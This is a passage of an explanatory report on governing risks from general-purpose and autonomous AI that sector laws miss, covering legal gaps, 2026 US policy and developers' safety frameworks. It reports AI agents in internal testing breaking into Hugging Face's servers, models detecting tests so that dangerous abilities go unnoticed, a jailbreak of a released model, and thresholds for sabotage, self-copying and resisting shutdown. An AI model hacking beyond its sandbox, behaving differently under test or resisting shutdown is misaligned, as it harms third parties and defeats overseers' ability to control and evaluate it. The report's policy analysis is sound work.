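# Governing the risks of autonomous and general-purpose AI that sector rules do not cover

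## Why sector rules miss some risks of general-purpose and autonomous AI

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The chatbots and coding assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on such models. Governments already regulate much of what people do with them. Banking law still applies when a bank uses AI to decide on loans, as medical law does when a hospital uses it to read scans. But some risks come from the abilities of the model itself, whoever uses it, and some can arise inside the company developing it before that company has sold anything. Since about 2023, lawmakers, companies and researchers have disagreed about how to govern those risks and whether doing so requires new laws.

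### How sector rules work

Sector rules are laws that govern a product or service in one field of use, such as medicine, aviation or banking. In the United States, for example, the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, so a company generally has to seek authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a program that finds tumours. By 2025 the agency had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If the program misses a tumour, the patient can sue the manufacturer for a defective device or the clinician for poor care.

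All of this depends on knowing what the product is and what it is for, and on having a seller who answers for it and a regulator whose staff understand the field. Testing also depends on knowing what the product is for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that a system with a single task gives evaluators an obvious target, a bounded set of inputs and results that a second team can reproduce. For example, evaluators can check whether a tumour detector finds the tumours in a set of held-back scans.

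A general-purpose model has no single intended task. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and through that training it also learns to draft contracts, debug programs and explain how viruses spread. The UK government, whose AI policy relied on existing regulators, conceded in February 2024 that such systems "do not currently fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator".

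The same document gives a hypothetical example of who is held responsible when an AI tool causes harm. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a software company, which built it on a foreign developer's general-purpose model. The tool discriminates, and a rejected candidate brings a claim. Equality law tends to make the accountancy firm liable, although it is the party least able to find or fix the fault.

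No one can list all of a model's abilities on the day its training ends. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that overall performance improves fairly smoothly as models grow, while particular skills can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how often this happens. Users also discover abilities after training. For example, telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. Further training or access to tools can also add abilities that nobody tested before release. Testing has since become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

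*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than models. Because a model has no purpose of its own, rules for models can only target technical properties such as size, which are poor proxies for harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) suggests that existing regulators handle general-purpose AI within their own fields and that a national AI regulator cover direct uses outside those fields.

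The case for regulating AI by application is strong in hiring, lending and medicine, but weaker where the dangerous use belongs to no regulated field. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued early on that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities can pose a risk even in a setting that looks harmless, such as a homework helper that can also explain how to attack a power grid.

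### Frontier models, compute and tests

The debate is mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Statutes usually pick them out by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. About two are used to make the model's prediction, and about four to work out how to correct the model.

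Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 10^26. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 800 years for the smaller run. Ten thousand of these chips would finish it in about a month and the larger run in nine or ten months. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations as a trigger, and California's statute uses 10^26.

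An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task through many steps without a person approving each one. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish this from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model tends to do it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set by a developer or a law, at which a model is considered able to cause severe harm unless someone adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers. For example, if an evaluation shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the model has crossed a threshold, and the developer might add filters or hold back the release.

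### Help with biological and cyber weapons

Suppose a chatbot helps someone with little training grow a dangerous virus. Laboratories that handle deadly pathogens face oversight of their internal operations, but a would-be attacker does not register as a laboratory. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, a control that the UK government named as a priority for 2024. Police can act once they learn of a plot. These controls apply to the material or the attacker, but not to the company that developed the chatbot's model or its decision to release it.

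In practice, developers have made that decision. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. They add that most such risk management remained voluntary.

Releasing a model can also be hard to undo. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, which are the learned values that make it run. Within a week, users had posted the weights on public websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. Once thousands of people have copied a file, nobody can recall it the way a regulator can recall a drug.

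*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* replies that such a threat still depends on real-world skills and materials, and that weapons control has its own experts, treaties and material controls. That is a good reason to strengthen DNA screening, but the argument applies much less to cyberattacks, which need no restricted material and are often carried out by criminals or foreign states beyond a regulator's reach.

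### Agents outside their developer's control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring that there be no clear path to regaining control. Even a brief escape raises the question of who would act. American lawyers have been considering who that could be since July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing, one of them unreleased, broke into the servers of the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

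The Department of Justice is the obvious agency to act on hacks by AI agents, because it enforces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but in these cases no employee told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, who would not turn to a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks a company that has seen its agents hack once can hardly plead ignorance the next time. Others whom Johnson interviewed looked to the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice and fine the developer.

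A victim could also sue, but liability law has a gap for AI agents too. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit on the job, even if it hired and trained them with care. An AI system is not an employee and owes no legal duties of its own, so the victim has to prove that the company or its staff were negligent. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, thinks that may be quite difficult, because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in testing a frontier model and because the developer holds the evidence. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, data-protection law in Britain and the EU still requires the hacked organisation to report a breach of personal data, but the position of the agent's developer is much less clear.

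These routes all become available only after the harm has occurred. A large judgment or fine might still lead developers to contain their tests better. But none of these routes gives an official a reason to inspect the test environment beforehand, and a test of this kind can go wrong even when no product is on sale and no customer is involved.

### AI research automation

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering, including building their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers from frontier companies, government and universities. Companies were already using their best models for this work, often before releasing them. One employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

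The workshop identified two dangers. As AI systems do more of the research, people understand and supervise less of it. If progress speeds up as a result, everyone outside the company also has less time to notice a new ability and prepare for it. Participants disagreed sharply about how far automation would go. Some expected rapid acceleration and others an early plateau, but they broadly agreed that extreme acceleration was possible and worth preparing for now.

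When a company uses an AI system only internally, it is hard to name a sector regulator that would act. The company has sold nothing, no customer has complained, and perhaps no one has been harmed yet. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace the difficulty to an assumption from product law that risk begins when a product enters the market. But internal use can be riskier, because staff may work with versions that comply with any request, and may let them change company code or start new training runs. These systems also change continuously, so there is no release date on which an inspector would naturally examine them.

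Law can regulate what happens inside a company before it sells a product. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reviewed the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, experimental aircraft and reactor research, and found controls that begin well before a product reaches customers. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the FDA before testing begins. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, adds banking, where teams of examiners work inside the largest banks. The gap in sector rules is therefore narrower than it first appears, and it comes more from history than from principle. Legislatures singled out those activities as hazardous in themselves, but sector law does not yet treat AI development that way.

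Newer AI laws fill part of this gap. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York statutes mention internal use but leave key terms undefined, and that a 2025 federal bill allowed enforcement only after a system left the company. Toner and colleagues caution that the EU's AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

### Origins, 2023 to 2025

The argument for rules aimed at frontier models took shape in 2023, and its early documents are now mainly of historical interest. In May, Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models for nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, building other AI systems, and spreading copies of themselves. In July, Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that sector rules would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed because dangerous abilities arise unexpectedly, developers cannot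 reliably prevent misuse, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reporting to government and possibly licences, but acknowledged that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose such severe risks. In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required frontier developers to share safety-test information with the US government. In November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, where they declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI.

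Legislation proved harder to enact. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have made developers assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm before releasing it to the public, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, as part of what Fortune (2026) describes as a hands-off approach meant to speed up American AI. Britain said in 2024 that every country would eventually need legislation, but Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* reported that in January 2026 Britain still relied on sector regulators applying principles.

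### The positions

People who accept that the gap exists draw very different conclusions from it, and some doubt that it matters much. The main positions run roughly from least to most restrictive:

- Existing law, together with voluntary cooperation between companies and government, is enough.
- Developers should write their own safety frameworks, which tie capability thresholds to safeguards and to decisions about release.
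- The law should make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.
- A public regulator should enforce binding safety duties, as in the EU.
- Private bodies licensed by government should judge whether a developer's measures are adequate. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes this route.
- Government should be able to block a dangerous model or slow automated AI research. The Frontier Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".
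- The law should prohibit superintelligent AI outright, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026.

The politics are unsettled. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace that same month, President Trump dismissed the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

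Four questions divide these positions:

- Which developers and models should the rules cover?
- Can anyone measure dangerous autonomy before it does harm?
- Do companies keep safety commitments that no one enforces?
- Should states, national governments or international bodies write the rules?

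## The view that existing law and voluntary cooperation are enough

Supporters of the least restrictive position argue that governments already have most of the law they need. Hacking and fraud are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI, injured people can sue, and the United States can restrict exports of sensitive technology. Where those powers are not enough, officials can ask companies to cooperate. President Trump put the view most bluntly in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Boak reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Academics and free-market analysts have made the case in more detail, and some of them object to what the administration has done.

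### Punishing harmful uses

An engineer repairing a hospital's network and a criminal attacking it use the same skill at finding software flaws. They differ in intent and permission, both of which already matter in criminal law. Restricting an AI model with this skill would burden the engineer too. Rozen and Alper (2026) report in *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* that Trump has repeatedly said the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies are enough protection.

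David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, says that securities law and other existing powers would penalise a company that failed to fix problems its own controls or auditors had uncovered. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts, so an auditor's warning would make it much riskier for a company to keep telling investors that all was well. But the law protects investors, so a company that disclosed the danger could carry on, and outsiders harmed by its AI agents would need another remedy.

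Safety advocates told Rozen and Alper that these powers address harm only after it occurs. Most law works that way, and the threat of punishment deters people. The objection is stronger when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for, or when nobody intended it, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

On September 30 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revealed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosures and their containment of agents, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage*. If the FTC can force companies to change how they test their agents, the case for relying on existing law will look considerably stronger.

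### Forecasts, incumbents and China

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a fuller theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to build useful applications and reorganise their work around them. They also distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the record of earlier fires, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, or a tested theory to use instead. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think governments should not base costly restrictions on such estimates.

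Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and courts, but a weaker one for AI research automation, where developers are the first users of their own models. Criminals can also use AI without waiting for institutions to adapt. Nobody can show that the probability of catastrophe is low if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this uncertainty by favouring policies that would help across many possible futures.

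Another argument against new regulation is that it would favor large AI developers. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and let government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors, according to AI Central. Large developers already employ safety teams and pay for outside evaluations, while a small rival would have to start from nothing if the law required both.

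That incentive is real, but a rule can profit a large company and still protect the public. OpenAI's record also fits the theory poorly. AI Central reports that the company dropped its opposition to California's safety bills only in September 2026, but it would have had reason to support them earlier if it expected such laws to shut out its rivals. Whether rules burden small developers depends largely on whether legislators exempt them.

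The administration's main economic argument, as Trump puts it, is that government restrictions would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones. A related argument about safety is that holding back an American model gains only a few months if a Chinese developer will soon publish one with the same abilities. How much that delay is worth depends on what people do with the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the competitive argument in September, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he wanted the government's help with international coordination.

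### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would build society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover. They contrast this with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

They expect nonproliferation to fail as it becomes cheaper to build a model of any given ability. They also consider it brittle, because a single leak can defeat it if public safety depends on a few companies restricting access to their models, and one flaw affects everyone if everyone relies on the same few models. They therefore favour defences close to where the harm would occur. A request for a marketing email doesn't show whether the user plans to send it as part of a fraud, but an email provider can detect suspicious links and thousands of identical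 messages.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor some new rules. They support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, so their position is closer to that of the supporters of disclosure laws than to Trump's.

Cybersecurity offers the best test of resilience so far. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations and expanded access to about 200 in June. These organisations could look for and repair flaws in their own systems. But they had a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone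 else, so resilience in this case depended for a time on restricted access.

The time defenders need depends partly on the technology. A software company can write and distribute a fix in days, though many customers install it late. Developing vaccines and building the factories to make them takes far longer, so a short head start would help much less against a new pathogen.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

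Trump turned much of this view into policy with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
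2. A developer can ask whether a model under development reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

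Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

An early unsigned draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, and some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI". By May the draft was voluntary and already ruled out licensing, but it allowed the government up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

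Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could run the review alongside their other preparations and release on schedule. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that he also said the process should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", so a routine new version would not qualify. This makes participation less burdensome for developers, but the shorter review gives defenders up to 60 fewer days to find and repair flaws.

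The rest of the order follows the resilience argument fairly closely. It created a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with industry volunteers, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. It also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions rely on existing statutes on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, so prosecutors must prove the same things as before.

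The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model could give expert help with a pathogen, or do most of the work of building its successor, without becoming a covered frontier model. The test also leaves out autonomy. A cyber benchmark might well flag the models most able to break out of a secure test environment, since an agent needs hacking skill to do so, but it would not measure whether a model tends to try. The timetable also misses models that a company uses only internally, because it counts back from a planned release to partners.

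### What officials and companies have built since

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, officials finished the framework by their August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials took invited companies through the text but did not plan to publish it. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark, but not for the framework. An official's only explanation for not publishing the framework was that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not released it on September 10.

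Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended the briefings. Attendees told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions (*Scoop*, 2026). Excluding open models spares smaller developers a review, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

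One reported provision, which goes beyond the order's text, would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the 30 days and limit access by the developer's own employees. This would be a rare federal check on internal use, but it would come late, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. By then, staff may have been using them for months.

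Because of the secrecy, critics can now use the incumbency argument against the administration. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers worried customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Semafor reported that companies that officials did not brief may not volunteer, because they know too little about the process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a safety rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the text to write its own law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the Frontier Act, wants a civilian agency in charge instead.

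Testing has become less public too. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Since the order, the national cyber director has told the federal testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, from the investment site Value The Markets. There are good reasons to keep a detailed guide to a model's hacking skills secret, but if both the evaluations and the threshold are secret, outsiders cannot check whether voluntary review is finding anything.

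On September 29, Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord. It suggests that each company monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, empower an internal verification team, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord also says "it may make sense to codify" the measures later.

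AI Central dismissed the accord as a promise to do what the companies were already doing, with no deadlines. The companies later agreed to deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In December they agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of 2026. By then they are also to announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Board committees should review compliance by January 31, 2027.

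These controls address the escape of agents, which the June order's benchmark does not measure, so voluntary cooperation has widened in response to events. Representative Ro Khanna's complaint that auditors would report to the executives whose work they check still applies. He wants auditors to answer to an independent federal agency instead.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licences, the administration took two models off the market. In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, the Commerce Department cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Export law can apply inside the country because it has long treated releasing controlled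 technology to a foreign national there as an export.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The letter did not explain the concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) relayed reports that Amazon had told the administration of a jailbreak affecting Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about Chinese access to the model. Without a published finding, outsiders could not judge how serious the jailbreak was or whether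 other companies' models had the same weakness.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That is as much a political judgment as a technical one, and other developers can learn little from it about how to avoid the same treatment.

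The government treated OpenAI more mildly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This was a request, but OpenAI could see what Commerce had just done to a competitor.

These weeks give some support to the view that existing law is enough. Officials learned of a possible danger and acted without waiting for Congress. They narrowed the restriction once they could, removed it in under three weeks, and left no permanent licensing office. The directive even covered the company's own employees. In September Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and gave this as a reason that no further guardrails were necessary.

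Export control was a poor fit for the problem, though. The letter did not mention American criminals, who could use a jailbreak just as well, and the restriction shut out foreign researchers who posed no threat. It also came after release, and companies had no published standard to meet beforehand. They had little prospect of challenging the decision because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for such controls, exempts the controls from the usual public notice requirements and from most court review. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that federal approval of frontier models lacks a set process.

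The first reading is right that the government had the power to act quickly, which is valuable when a danger is real. But an official with broad discretion can also act quickly against a company for bad reasons. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was suing over it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the June order's provision on trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The export controls do not prove that this happened, but it is hard to rule out without published reasons.

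The episode also casts doubt on how voluntary cooperation is, because a developer deciding whether to submit a model for review now knows that Commerce can abruptly cut off its customers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" and fears it will be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against nonproliferation also counts against the export controls. Anthropic objects to arbitrary power too, but says that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

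## Safety frameworks that developers set for themselves

The government had no published standard for the Anthropic models it restricted in June 2026, but Anthropic had one in its own safety framework. Most such frameworks are built on if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises safeguards or a halt if the ability appears. For instance, it might promise to lock down a model's weights and monitor everything the model does inside the company if the model can do the work of its research staff. The developer chooses the abilities, tests and safeguards.

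### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

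Of the twelve policies, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only six list automated AI research as a threat, and the policies of Meta and the Emirati company G42 list neither automated AI research nor loss of control. A company could therefore publish the policy it promised in Seoul without committing to anything on the risks that sector rules cover least.

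People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on if-then commitments. Someone who thinks AI will never automate research gives up little by promising to stop if it does. The developer pays for safeguards only when a test result gives it a reason to. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, because the rule depends on a test result rather than a forecast. However, somebody still has to decide which abilities are dangerous and trust the tests for them.

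Frameworks also change faster than statutes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. After readers found a threshold in the first version ambiguous, Anthropic published a clearer definition within six weeks (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers also know their own models best. They can test versions that rarely refuse a request, and they can see how much their own staff rely on AI. Google DeepMind applies this argument to AI research. Terrorists or spies might try harder than the company's testers to get help with a weapon, but no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. The company's own rate of progress is therefore good evidence of what its models can do. These arguments are sound, but the developer also has the most to lose from delaying a model.

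### The current thresholds

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 of July 8, 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 of April 17, 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), at version 2 of April 15, 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. These are their thresholds for AI research automation and loss of control:

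| Developer | Threshold | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High-stakes misalignment: a system has enough access and independence that serious sabotage is plausible | Report publicly on the system's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D: AI could replace all research staff, or AI has doubled the rate of progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue much stronger security, assess alignment; delay only in some competitive situations |
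| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High: every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable engineer | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical: fully automated AI research | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness: the model might significantly undermine human control | Assess the risk periodically, including from internal use |
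| Google DeepMind | Acceleration or automation of AI research | Make a safety case before release or high-risk internal use; strengthen security |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's models would cross its threshold for automated research if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, plausibly caused by AI itself, would also cross it. Progress would have to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

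Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the work does not always bring twice the progress.

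The threshold for high-stakes misalignment concerns loss of control. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The concern is that such systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

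Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy in two parts. The first contains plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For automated research, Anthropic recommends in the second part that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including foreign states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

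Many of Anthropic's current commitments concern disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance, must also approve it. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The trust can also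 request a review at other times.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a model past the automated-research threshold and is clearly ahead of everyone else. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a careless competitor is close behind, the policy does not require a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

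Its reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful one sets the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This worry is sensible for a single company, but every company can say the same of the others, and then none of them stops. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it says that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

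### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its safety framework, OpenAI sets thresholds for three "tracked" categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level of self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. At that point the framework requires stronger security.

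The Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if it had "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if for several months it produced new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Its example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. OpenAI would then have to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which is the strictest consequence in the table. In September 2026 the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and should not be pursued until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

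This framework covers loss of control mostly in a second group, the "research" categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. These include a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine safeguards. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and describe a plausible path to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025, it decided that its threat models for autonomy were not mature enough.

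The research categories still have some effect. For example, if a model has High cyber ability and can work unsupervised for long periods, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against the model itself as well as against malicious users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written with California and EU law in mind, also covers some internal use where a model might get around oversight.

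### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

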